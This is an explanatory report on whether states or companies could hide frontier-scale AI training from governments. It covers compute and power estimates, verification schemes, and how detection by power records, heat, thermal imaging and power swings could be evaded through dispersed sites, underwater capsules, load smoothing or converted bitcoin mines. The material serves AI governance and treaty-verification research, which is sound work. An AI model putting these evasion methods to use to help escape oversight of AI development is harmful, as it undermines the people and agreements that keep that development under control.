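# Can frontier-scale AI training be hidden from governments?

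## What training a frontier model takes, and what hiding it would mean

Frontier-scale AI training produces the most capable AI models of the day. It takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips running together for months, as much power as a city uses, large buildings, billions of dollars and a skilled staff. Researchers in AI governance, the field that studies how societies might control AI, disagree about whether a company or a state could do this without any government finding out. Much of their work on the question borrows from arms control, because two states that agree to limit AI training will each want assurance that the other is not training in secret. A regulator within a single country has a similar problem with any company that fails to report its training.

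### What a training run is

An AI model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A training run is one continuous effort to produce or improve a model by using many chips to adjust those numbers. Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of data, mostly text. Developers then usually add reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, such as writing a proof or a piece of code, and the developers' software scores the attempts and adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring ones more likely. Inference is running a trained model to produce outputs. Training and inference overlap, because the model's attempts during RL are produced by inference.

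The size of a run is the total number of arithmetic operations in it, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, give two ways to estimate it. One starts from the hardware:

total FLOP = chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Nvidia's H100, the AI chip that analysts use as a reference, peaks near 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit number format that is standard for training. No training run reaches that peak, because chips spend some of their time waiting for data from memory or for an earlier calculation to finish. Language-model runs typically achieve between 20 and 60 percent of the peak, a share called the utilisation. Leading runs last two to four months.

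The other estimate multiplies six by the number of parameters and by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The six is the number of operations per parameter for each token, about two to compute the model's prediction and about four to work out the correction. This gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, and a more detailed count gives 4.06 × 10²⁵. The hardware formula is roughly consistent with these figures. At 40 percent utilisation, the 16,384 H100s Meta used would have performed about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and needed 67 days to reach 3.8 × 10²⁵.

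The hardware formula is the more useful of the two for finding a hidden run. Developers may treat a model's design and the size of its dataset as trade secrets, as Erben and colleagues point out, but an outsider can roughly estimate the number of chips from public information or from the company that hosts them. The formula also shows that a developer trying to hide a run could use half as many chips for twice as long, though runs of more than a year seem unlikely, which limits how few chips it could use. The largest run recorded by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, is that of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI), at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Spread over a full year at 40 percent utilisation, it would still take some 40,000 H100s. Newer runs are probably larger. Developers seldom publish the figure, but Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training compute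 for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020.

Developers also use their chips for work other than the final training run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its computing power roughly equally between inference and R&D in 2025, and that most of its R&D computing power in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. So the formula gives a minimum. A covert project (an organised effort to develop advanced AI while keeping it secret from a government that would object) would need more chips for experiments, unless it could copy methods that others had already worked out.

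### Why the chips sit together, and how much power they draw

Pretraining is hard to spread out because the chips have to exchange results constantly. Developers split the training data among many groups of chips. Each group calculates its own correction to the model's parameters, and all the groups must combine their corrections before the next step. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) explains that large-scale training therefore links thousands of chips through high-bandwidth connections, while efficient inference needs only dozens or low hundreds of closely connected chips, with little more than text passing between groups. This is why developers usually train on a single enormous campus. However, Google trained its early Gemini models across several data centres with fast links between them, and low-communication training, in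 which distant groups of chips exchange updates only occasionally, could further reduce the need to keep chips together.

A single H100 chip draws 700 watts, about as much as an average American home, according to the proposed treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The processors, memory, network cards and fans in its server also draw power. From the manufacturer's datasheet for the whole server, Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s and their servers would draw about 130 megawatts (MW), or 1.3 kilowatts per chip. Epoch AI estimates that cooling the building and other overheads add 20 to 50 percent, which would bring the whole facility to about 155 to 195 MW. A small city such as Albany, New York, needs a little under 50 MW.

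A site with 100,000 H100s would have matched the largest in the world in mid-2024. Today it would not come close. Since data centres now hold many kinds of chip, analysts convert their capacity into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s with the same peak performance. These are the five sites with the most IT power, the power for the computing hardware alone, in Epoch AI's latest data:

| Site | Owner | Users | IT power (MW) | Capacity (H100e) |
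|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

The numbers are estimates from satellite images, permits and company statements. Roughly four in five of the power figures should be right to within a factor of 1.4, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. These figures measure capacity, and average consumption is usually 60 to 80 percent of that. A site does not necessarily host a single training run, since an operator can divide it among many jobs and customers.

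Colossus 2 needs about 0.84 kilowatts per H100e, against 1.3 for actual H100s, because newer chips do more work per watt. At that rate, a site with the capacity of 100,000 H100s needs about 85 MW before cooling, so anyone trying to conceal it would have a third less power and heat to hide than with actual H100s. The largest sites are growing further beyond that size, and by Epoch AI's count the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. All five sites in the table are in the United States. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, which is roughly 100,000 H100e.

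In September 2026, Epoch AI's database covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI had not yet catalogued the rest, but most of it is probably not hidden from governments. The database concentrates on sites that will reach about 100 MW, mostly in the United States, and a government can know about much that a public database leaves out.

### What could be hidden, and from whom

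A hidden site is a data centre whose existence or nature is unknown to the government in question. Officials may not have noticed the building, or may mistake it for a warehouse or an ordinary data centre. Investigators look for its signature, meaning any observable trace of a training effort, such as heat, power draw, purchases or hiring.

A data center's owner or user can be unknown even when the building is in plain view. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from cloud companies, so knowing who owns a site often doesn't show who trains there. SpaceXAI owns Colossus 1, for instance, but Anthropic uses it. Epoch AI lists no user for a site in Denton, Texas, that belongs to the cloud company CoreWeave. CoreWeave knows its own customers, and American officials could presumably ask it, but a foreign analyst could not identify the user from a satellite photograph.

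Hidden use is training that the government does not know about, carried out at a data centre that it does know about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats this separately from the search for hidden sites. Under its scheme, verifiers check that declared computing was what its operators declared, that known data centres have no unexplained use, and that nobody holds hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) also distinguishes unauthorised data centres from unauthorised training runs. The distinction matters because the evidence differs. A thermal image may help an analyst find a building, but learning what the chips inside are doing requires records, instruments on the premises or a source on the staff.

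A government might also know about the site, the company and the run but not know what model it produced. The model is a file, and its developer can decline to release it or could show examiners a different, weaker model. Scher and Thiergart treat this as a separate verification problem, in which examiners have to make sure that the model they test is the one the developer trained or put to use.

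How hard it is to hide training depends on who is hiding it and from whom. A company hiding from its own government faces a regulator with legal powers over its records, suppliers and employees. Scher and Thiergart expect such companies to be less capable of evasion than states, more law-abiding, and likely to have whistleblowers. A state hiding from another state controls its own permit offices and electricity records, and it can put a data centre inside a military base. The other state has to rely on human sources, whatever inspections a treaty allows, and national technical means, which are a state's own tools for watching others without their consent, such as satellites and signals interception.

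A state can also work with a company, and then a suspicious permit or an employee's complaint goes to an authority that already knows about the programme. Scher and Thiergart focus mostly on states, and they assume an opponent that will spend billions of dollars on AI and perhaps billions more on avoiding detection. They warn against judging what such an opponent could do by what today's companies do, because companies often choose a method to save some money. These states could easily afford a secret programme that cost 30 percent more than an open one.

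### Why it matters whether large runs can go unseen

Some rules already depend on the size of a training run. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposed international agreements, four of which would limit training outright: one at 10²⁴ FLOP, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. The strictest, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would also require monitoring of clusters larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s.

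How hard a training compute limit is to police depends heavily on where it is set. At 40 percent utilisation, 100,000 H100s pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours and 10²⁵ in three days, but need more than nine months to pass 10²⁷. A site with 5,000 H100s, which draws only about 6 MW, would pass 10²⁴ in six days and 10²⁵ in two months, but would need sixteen years to pass 10²⁷.

These limits mean little if a party can exceed them unobserved. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that inspectors who cannot find hidden sites monitor only the computing power that its owners choose to show. Finding buildings need not take all the effort, however. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory onwards than hope to spot a secret data centre, and Koopmanschap and Barten allow that progress may come more easily in other areas. But states still need some assurance that others are complying. Baker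 and colleagues observe that states may refuse to limit their own AI development if they cannot trust others to do the same, because one-sided restraint could leave them at a disadvantage. Doubt about detection could therefore make an agreement fail even if nobody intended to cheat.

Scher and Thiergart note that people use "frontier" both for the most capable models at a given time and for any model above some dangerous level of capability. Whether training can be hidden depends partly on which is meant. A developer who wanted to match the leading models in secret would have to hide about five times as much computation each year as the year before. A project that aimed at a fixed level of capability would have less to hide as time went on. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that training methods become about three times as efficient every year, so a model that took 10,000 H100s to train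 in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024.

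## Three answers and the argument for each

Writers on secret AI training give roughly three answers to whether it could work. Some think frontier-scale training is too large to hide. Others think a determined state, or even a company, could hide serious work. A third group expects that a cheating state could hide only a small share of the world's chips, and asks whether that share would be enough to matter. These answers conflict less than they seem to, because the writers often have in mind different hiders, different observers and very different amounts of computing power.

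### Too large to hide

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study how governments can regulate AI through its computing power, think governments should be able to keep track of frontier training. Their reasoning appears in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, an article from a publication on AI policy. They were answering a worry that developers would swap giant data centres for many smaller ones, and that governments would then lose track of who had the chips. As premises, the argument is roughly this:

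1. Only about a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity to train a frontier model, even counting all of each company's sites together.
2. A government can follow those companies' chip purchases, wherever the chips end up.
3. Cloud companies know which customers rent large amounts of computing power, because they record how heavily each one uses the chips and how much data it moves. If they shared this information, a customer could not escape notice by splitting a run among several of them.
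4. Anyone building in secret would need a great deal of money, scarce sites and scarce chips. Sites small enough to escape notice would need so much fibre-optic cable between them that the construction work would show.

So a government can still find out who is training frontier models, even when the training takes place at many sites.

This argument is mostly about who owns the chips. A company that spreads a training run across ten campuses instead of one still owns the same chips, and the list of companies to watch stays short. The article adds that future models will probably need about ten times as much computing power, which would make the chips harder to gather unnoticed. But the argument depends on the companies answering to the government that is monitoring them. It barely applies to a state that controls its own cloud companies and doesn't want a rival to know what they are doing.

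Scott Alexander makes a similar case for that harder setting in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post on Astral Codex Ten. It explains the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a scenario by a group of forecasters in which the United States and China distrust each other but agree to control AI chips jointly. Alexander argues that most chips sit in data centres the size of small cities, which use whole power plants' worth of electricity and are "hard to hide". He says inspectors can trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of most advanced chips. New chips are easier still to track, since only a few companies design them and a few factories make them, all in the United States, China or countries that depend on one of the two.

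This version depends on both governments ordering their companies to sell only to licensed customers and letting each other's auditors check compliance. A foreign intelligence service working alone would have to get the sales records some other way.

### What several weak signals add up to

Neither version needs any single trace to be reliable. Cankaya, in *Are you secretly training AI?*, a short course project from 2024, argued that a developer might mask individual signatures, such as power use or cooling equipment, but that the combination makes detection feasible at large scale. The arithmetic behind this is simple. Suppose a secret project leaves five traces: heat, electricity records, building permits, chip purchases and the movements of its staff. Suppose each has a 30 percent chance of exposing the project, and that the five are independent, meaning that missing one makes investigators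 no more likely to miss another. The project stays hidden only if all five fail to expose it, so the chance of exposure is

1 − 0.7⁵ = 1 − 0.168 = 0.832

or about 83 percent. The 30 percent is only an illustration, but five rather poor signals do make a good detector if they really are independent.

The five traces probably aren't independent, because whatever makes a project good at hiding one tends to make it good at hiding the others. Suppose half of all secret projects are careful, with a 10 percent chance of exposure from each trace, and the other half are careless, with a 50 percent chance from each. The average chance per trace is still 30 percent, but investigators would catch 97 percent of the careless projects and only 41 percent of the careful ones, or 69 percent overall. A state that expects others to be watching will presumably be careful, so 41 percent is the more relevant figure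 for a treaty. If all five traces always succeeded or failed together, the chance of catching a project would be 30 percent, the same as with a single trace.

A single decision can also remove several signals. A state that builds inside a military base can hide its permits and electricity records from outsiders, which leaves three signals and a 66 percent chance of exposure. If it also makes its own chips, there may be no foreign sales records either, and the chance falls to 51 percent.

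False alarms are another difficulty. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of about 500 data centres worldwide with more than 10 MW of capacity. If each of the five signals had a 5 percent chance of flagging any given innocent site, and investigators treated one signal as grounds for suspicion, they would suspect about 113 innocent sites. Requiring two signals would cut the false alarms to about 11, but it would also cut the chance of catching the secret project from 83 percent to 47 percent, even if the signals were fully independent.

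Baker and colleagues base their verification scheme on something close to the many-signals argument. They propose six "largely independent" layers: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer, if states implemented it fully, could verify compliance without the others. However, they expect that cheaters could get around the three technical layers until there is much more research. The other three already exist in some form but depend heavily on people, so a project with a small, loyal staff would weaken all of them to some degree. They treat satellite images, which are prominent in public discussion of hidden data centres, as a less robust supplement.

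They also point out that a cheater can choose how to cheat. If investigators have an 83 percent chance of finding a secret building but only a 20 percent chance of noticing secret training at a known one, the cheater will use the known one, and the chance of detection will be 20 percent. Extra signals help only if they cover the method the cheater chooses.

### A determined state or company could hide serious work

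Scher and Thiergart expect low-communication training to let a wealthy state divide a forbidden run among sites that are each too small to attract attention, for example twenty sites with 5,000 H100s each instead of one with 100,000. AI chips don't look very distinctive, and a state could probably disguise anything unusual about their cooling. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings.

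This argument has two weaknesses. Scher and Thiergart base their expectation about divided training on what they call a "cursory understanding" of the research as of 2024. They also think a state could probably hide each 5,000-chip site "if they have the chips to begin with", which leaves open how it would get 100,000 chips without anyone noticing. They would still monitor construction as well as chips, and they allow that watching data centres may be enough in a less adversarial setting such as domestic regulation.

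Baker and colleagues warn that inspectors would struggle with underwater or otherwise hidden sites that had strong security. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) examined the underwater case for a training run on 100,000 H100e in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* They found that power and cooling would be manageable, and that the heat would probably not show at the surface except in shallow, calm water.

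Repairs would be much harder on the seabed. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips, about six times as many as Meta used, would be interrupted about every half hour. Many common faults need someone to reseat a connector or clean a fibre, and nobody can do that inside a sealed capsule. A state could install large numbers of spare chips and connections instead, but that would take a lot of money and time.

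Building underwater would also produce new traces. The capsules would have to come from yards able to build large pressure vessels, and only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines. Perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the power cables, and most commercial ships broadcast their positions. So signals can also be negatively correlated, since hiding the heat would make the construction easier to notice. Teague and colleagues consider underwater sites less likely than sites that are underground or disguised as ordinary industry. This counts against Baker and colleagues' example, but not much against their general warning.

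A different argument concerns companies. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an essay on an online forum, considers an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems do most of the work of AI research and progress becomes extremely fast. Its author argues that a company could go through one in secret, using data centres that everybody knows about, for these reasons:

- Most of the construction would happen beforehand, when building huge data centres looked like normal business.
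- A data centre that serves weak models to the public looks much like one that runs powerful models for the company's own research.
- AI systems could take over much of the research, so fewer people would know enough to leak it. The company could also use AI to monitor its remaining staff.
- The secret might need to last only a few months.

The essay also suggests motives for secrecy. A company might fear that its government would shut it down or nationalise it, or that competitors would speed up if they knew how far ahead it was. It could still earn money by selling weaker models. The essay's working guess for the cost is $10 billion to $100 billion, taken from the middle of a range of $70 million to $2 trillion, so it is too uncertain to support strong conclusions.

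The essay lists several objections: a company may need many customers to improve its models, foreign intelligence services would probably find out anyway, employees may talk, the energy use is hard to hide, and investors like to see products. The author calls these objections reasonable but thinks none of them is fatal, and judges a secret intelligence explosion "somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning". The essay assumes AI systems good enough to replace most of a research staff.

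### A small share, and whether it is enough

The AI Futures Project assumes some cheating will succeed. In *Plan A*, the United States and China inspect each other's data centres, and each assumes the other is hiding whatever it can. Alexander reports the group's estimates that inspectors could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips and that a project with the remaining 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

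A project with far fewer chips than everyone else can run fewer experiments, so it makes slower progress. It can copy leaked training methods but not chips. In the scenario, the two governments therefore allow legal computing power to grow while tightly limiting improvements in methods. The secret project falls further behind in chips and has little to copy. On this view, an agreement can tolerate an undiscovered site if the agreement achieves its purpose before the site's owners can do anything decisive with the site.

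The conclusion is temporary because chips and training methods keep improving. Alexander expects that a dangerous model might one day need only as much hardware as a university laboratory has. At that point anybody could be hiding enough hardware to train one, and two countries that distrust each other could no longer verify an agreement.

The secret project might also take a shortcut by stealing the parameters of a finished model or by training its own model on the outputs of a better one, a technique called distillation. The AI Futures Project lists both among the problems that need more research, and says that its team members had different intuitions about secret projects and that substantial uncertainty remains. Its answer at least calls for a quantity rather than a yes or no, which is useful because a government deciding whether to sign an agreement needs to know how much its rival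 could hide and for how long.

### Different hiders, observers and amounts

| Source | Who hides | What they hide | Who is looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, reporting Heim and Pilz | A company | A frontier run, possibly over several sites | Its own government |
| Scher and Thiergart | A wealthy state | Sites of about 5,000 chips that together train one model | Another state |
| *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* | A company | What it does at known sites | The public and much of its own government |
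| AI Futures Project | A state that has signed an agreement | A small share of the world's chips | Another state with rights of inspection |

Some of the apparent conflict arises because the sources consider different settings. Heim, quoted in Transformer, thinks fears about decentralised training are overstated, but he also co-wrote Baker and colleagues' paper, which warns about hidden and dispersed sites. These views are consistent because the article is about governments keeping track of companies, while the paper is about methods that should work even against states determined to conceal violations.

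The amounts differ just as much. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that searchers could find most sites of 10,000 H100e or more if nobody was trying to conceal them. They can't rule out actively concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, though they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They say that the 10,000 figure rests on a single public analysis and that concealment needs more study. But if they are roughly right, Scher and Thiergart's 5,000-chip sites are below the size at which a search works well, and the city-sized campuses that Alexander describes are far above it.

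Inspectors might find 98.5 percent of the world's frontier AI chips and still miss enough for a training run that was at the frontier not long ago. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million such chips, so the missing 1.5 percent would be about 300,000. If each performed like an H100, they could repeat Grok 4's training run in about seven weeks. Alexander's point that most chips are hard to hide could therefore be true, but it doesn't show that a frontier-scale run would be hard to hide.

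### Where they really disagree

Some disagreements remain even when everyone has the same hider and the same amount of computing power in mind:

- How small can the sites be? Heim and Pilz think that the pieces of a divided frontier run would still be too large to keep secret, or would need conspicuous amounts of fibre. Scher and Thiergart think that twenty ordinary-looking sites could do the job. The answer depends on how much data the sites must exchange, and on how much efficiency a developer loses by exchanging less.
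- Does reinforcement learning change this? It needs fewer updates between chips than pretraining does, and Transformer concedes that it might remove the need for large sites and heavy fibre links. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI whom the article quotes, calls RL "something we don't understand as well".
- How many chips are already outside the records? All three answers lean on chip records to some extent. They are much less useful against a state that stockpiled chips before anyone began counting, or that makes its own.
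- Does knowing about a data centre tell a government what happens inside? Heim and Pilz rely on cloud companies to notice what their customers do. That works less well when the company that runs the data centre is also the one with something to hide.
- Do the signals fail together? If one decision by a competent state can suppress most of them, the 83 percent in the example above is far too high. If hiding one trace usually exposes another, as it does underwater, it may be too low.
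- Will people talk? Baker and colleagues count on staff for several of their layers of verification. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* expects AI to reduce the number of people who know anything worth telling.
- How much is enough? Besides matching the leading developers or reaching a fixed level of capability, the AI Futures Project uses a third standard, whether the project could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. A project could train a very capable model and still fall well short of that.

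## Electricity, heat and cooling

Nearly all the electricity that a data centre uses turns into heat, which the operator has to remove as fast as the chips produce it. If 100,000 H100s and their servers draw 130 MW, they give off 130 MW of heat for as long as the run lasts, whatever the design. A secret project has some choice over its power source and how it releases the heat, which affects who can notice. Many lawful businesses also use just as much power, which makes the project harder to single out.

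### From the power line to the chips

A site of that size normally takes its electricity from high-voltage transmission lines. A substation lowers the voltage, and switchboards distribute the power to the chips and cooling equipment in the halls. The local utility learns about the site early, because the owner has to request a connection and the utility has to check that its lines can carry the load. Foreign analysts can also see the lines in satellite images. Public images show the ones that feed aluminium smelters and desalination plants, which use similar amounts of power. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, it seems unlikely that any large data centre currently runs on buried lines.

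An operator that generates its own power instead of drawing it from the grid needs generators and fuel. The maker of a gas turbine knows who ordered it, and the gas supplier knows how much the site burns.

Utilities and grid operators often know little about what a large customer does with its power. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, found in *Assessment of Gaps in Existing Practices, Requirements, and Reliability Standards* (2026) that the operators who match supply to demand might not see the consumption of individual large customers. Its standards also don't require those customers to report how quickly their demand rises and falls.

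NERC is trying to fix this, for reasons unrelated to secret AI projects. In its May 2026 alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control*, NERC urges grid planners to ask each computing site whether it does AI training, inference, cryptocurrency mining or ordinary computing. It also recommends asking about on-site generators and how fast the site's demand can change, and reviewing a site again if its owner converts it, for example from a crypto mine to an AI training facility. Planners face no penalty for ignoring the alert. NERC also wants to register computing sites of 20 MW or more that connect at high voltage. At 1.3 kilowatts per H100, 20 MW would power about 15,000 chips, not counting cooling, so the 5,000-chip sites that worry Scher and Thiergart would fall well below the threshold.

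All of this mainly helps a government watching companies on its own territory, and even there a customer could lie about what the site is for.

### Where the heat goes

Air or liquid carries the heat away from the chips, and equipment on the roof or beside the building releases it outdoors. Large sites often use cooling towers, in which warm water runs through moving air. Some of the water evaporates, and that cools the rest. Evaporating a kilogram of water takes about 2.4 megajoules, so removing 130 MW by evaporation alone would take

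130 MW ÷ 2.4 MJ per kg ≈ 54 kg of water per second

or about 4.7 million litres a day, nearly two Olympic swimming pools. Actual use would differ somewhat. Some of the heat warms the air directly, which saves water, but operators also have to drain and replace water as minerals build up in it. Either way, whoever supplies the water would know about the customer, unless the site had its own wells or river intake.

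Dry cooling removes this trace because hardly any water leaves the system. The operator pumps a liquid through radiators and blows outside air across them, much as a car does. The air has to carry all the heat, so removing 130 MW takes about 7,200 cubic metres of air a second if the air warms by 15°C. Moving that much air takes a great many fans, which add to the electricity bill. Unlike evaporative towers, dry radiators also have to be hotter than the surrounding air to work, which may well make the site easier to find with a thermal camera.

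Cooling equipment is a poor guide to whether a data centre holds AI chips. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150 MW Meta site with 83,000 Nvidia GB200 chips. Each chip can draw up to 1.2 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling. But Meta put the chips in one of its traditional data centres, which had no liquid cooling, and installed units beside the racks to transfer heat from the liquid to the room's air. An analyst looking for the outdoor plant of a liquid-cooled building would not have found it. This supports Scher and Thiergart's suspicion that a state could disguise anything unusual about how AI chips are cooled.

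### What thermal cameras have shown

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* calls infrared imaging particularly promising for finding concealed data centres because heat is hard to mask. SatVu (2025), a company that sells thermal satellite images, released one of a very large bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, with a resolution of 3.5 metres. The company says it shows heat from rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards clearly enough to tell which parts of the site are running. Such images would help an inspector check whether an operator had shut down a hall.

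The best-known thermal images of an AI site came from an aircraft. In April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an American advocacy group, published pictures of the gas turbines at xAI's data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. They showed heat coming from 33 of the 35 turbines, although the city's mayor had said that only 15 were running. Aircraft can fly low enough to record details a few centimetres across, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, but a state can close its airspace to them. The Memphis pictures are good evidence that thermal imaging can disprove a claim about known equipment, but much weaker evidence that it can reveal an unknown site, because the data centre's location was already known.

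Searching a whole country is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a site with 10,000 H100e would have a floor area of roughly 2,000 square metres. At SatVu's resolution, the building would fill about 160 pixels, enough to distinguish it from its surroundings. The free thermal images from America's Landsat satellites have pixels about 100 metres across, so the same building would cover only a fifth of one pixel, and its heat would blend with that of the car park and neighbouring buildings. A searcher would therefore need many high-resolution images, or some other reason to look at a particular place. Clouds also block thermal infrared. Thermal cameras record surface temperatures, but most of a data centre's heat leaves in moving air or water vapour, so an image may show that equipment is hot without giving a reliable estimate of the site's power in megawatts.

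Neither set of pictures shows what the electricity was used for. The Texas site mines bitcoin, and hot chillers at an AI data centre would look much the same.

### Why training makes the power draw swing

Rapid swings in electricity demand are the energy signal that comes closest to identifying training. Pretraining requires chips to exchange results constantly, and they use close to full power while calculating but much less while waiting for an exchange to finish. Tens of thousands of chips do this at the same time, so the whole site's demand rises and falls.

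*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), by a team from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, reports power measurements from a large H100 training job. Most of the variation was at frequencies between once every five seconds and three times a second (0.2 to 3 Hz). The paper reports that swings at the largest jobs can reach tens or hundreds of megawatts. *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on hardware to reduce these swings, reports an almost instant 80 percent drop in power for a single H100. If 100,000 H100s dropped by that much at once, the site's demand would fall by 56 MW, more than two-fifths of its 130 MW.

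NERC has warned that a large data centre's demand may drop by 300 MW within moments and return just as suddenly, as E&E News reported in *AI power demand creates 'high likelihood, high impact' grid risks*. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) cites disturbance reports that link AI data centres to oscillations of about one cycle a second. Long transmission lines and groups of generators have natural frequencies in this range, and a load that pulses at one of those frequencies can make them oscillate harder. Choukse and colleagues compare the danger to an incident in January 2019, when a faulty power plant in Florida set off oscillations that continued until operators took it out of service. The plant was driving them with about 200 MW, less than the synchronised part of a large training job could reach.

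The pattern is useful because other kinds of computing mostly lack it. CIGRE USNC (2025), the American branch of an international association of power engineers, describes power demand as typically constant in traditional cloud data centres, highly variable in AI training, and less variable in inference. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) also reports that inference doesn't create electrical patterns similar to those of training.

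An ordinary electricity record would miss these swings, however, because utilities usually compare planned and actual consumption over intervals of 5 to 15 minutes. If the 130 MW site's load drops by 56 MW for a fifth of every second, a meter that averages over 15 minutes will show a steady 119 MW. This is why Koopmanschap and Barten can describe a data centre's load as flat while CIGRE USNC calls a training load highly variable. Detecting the swings requires fast recording equipment near the site, which NERC's alert recommends installing so that engineers can investigate disturbances.

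In principle, anyone on the same grid might detect a large enough oscillation from far away, because all the generators on a grid run at a shared frequency that can be measured at an ordinary wall socket. Tracing the oscillation to one site would be much harder, especially in a country with many legitimate training centres.

### Protecting the grid also hides the signal

Developers have good reasons to remove these swings. The swings can damage generators, and *EasyRider* reports that some data-centre projects have been refused because of the instability training can cause. The fixes fall into three groups.

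One method is software that gives the chips pointless calculations while they would otherwise be waiting. Microsoft's version reduced the training job's performance by less than 5 percent, and Meta's reduced it by less than 3 percent. Ardestani and colleagues report that Meta's version completely removed the training pulses across a whole cluster. An engineer turns it on with a single setting. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes a similar method that the company has used on real training jobs.

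Newer Nvidia chips have a feature that reduces power swings by stopping a chip's power from falling below a chosen floor. When Choukse and colleagues simulated a floor at 90 percent of the chip's rated power, the job used 10.5 percent more energy. Chips can still briefly exceed their rated power by 10 percent, so even with that floor, the power draw of a 100 MW job could swing between 90 and 110 MW.

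The last method is energy storage in the racks, which charges while the chips wait and discharges while they work. It wastes little energy, and Choukse and colleagues recommend combining it with smoothing on the chips. *EasyRider* uses this kind of hardware so that when power use drops by 80 percent, the draw from the grid falls gradually over tens of seconds.

A covert project could therefore remove its most distinctive electrical trace by smoothing its load as responsible operators already do, without inventing anything or buying anything suspicious. Smoothing does not reduce the total load or the heat, and filler calculations increase both. But a verifier can no longer treat a steady load as a sign that no training is happening, and this will become more of a problem as smoothing spreads.

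### Mines, smelters and ordinary data centres

Without the swings in power draw, a training site is still a large load that runs day and night. That rules out most buildings, since shops and offices use less power at night. It doesn't rule out paper mills, chemical plants, chip factories, big hospitals, cold-storage warehouses, or three other kinds of site that deserve a closer look.

Bitcoin mines are probably the best match. They are large halls full of computer chips that run around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US Energy Information Administration count of 137 US mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each, with some as large as 500 MW. Mining machines work independently, so their power use shouldn't rise and fall together. But a mine that became an AI site and smoothed its load would look much as it had before, with the same power line and utility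 account. NERC wants grid planners to ask about this kind of conversion.

Aluminium smelters use enough power to hide a frontier-scale data centre, but they also take in raw material and ship out metal. A smelter would look suspicious if it kept drawing full power after those deliveries and shipments stopped. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* raises the possibility of sending inspectors to every smelter to check that none has become a secret data centre. This is feasible for smelters because they are few and easy to list.

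It is less feasible for ordinary data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a range of 335 to 1,325 of them worldwide with more than 10 MW, which is probably too low because it leaves out many company-owned and Chinese sites. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that more than four-fifths of data-centre electricity went to work other than AI. That share has probably fallen since, but large data centres unrelated to AI are still common.

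Sudden changes in demand don't prove that AI training is taking place either. On 22 July 2026, a fault on a transmission line caused many data centres in Northern Virginia to switch to backup power. About 3,000 MW of demand left the grid, and Texas RE's *Large Load Risk* reports that the frequency spiked across the Eastern Interconnection, the grid that serves most of eastern North America. The drop in demand was caused by equipment that protects computers from power disturbances, which works the same way whatever the computers are doing.

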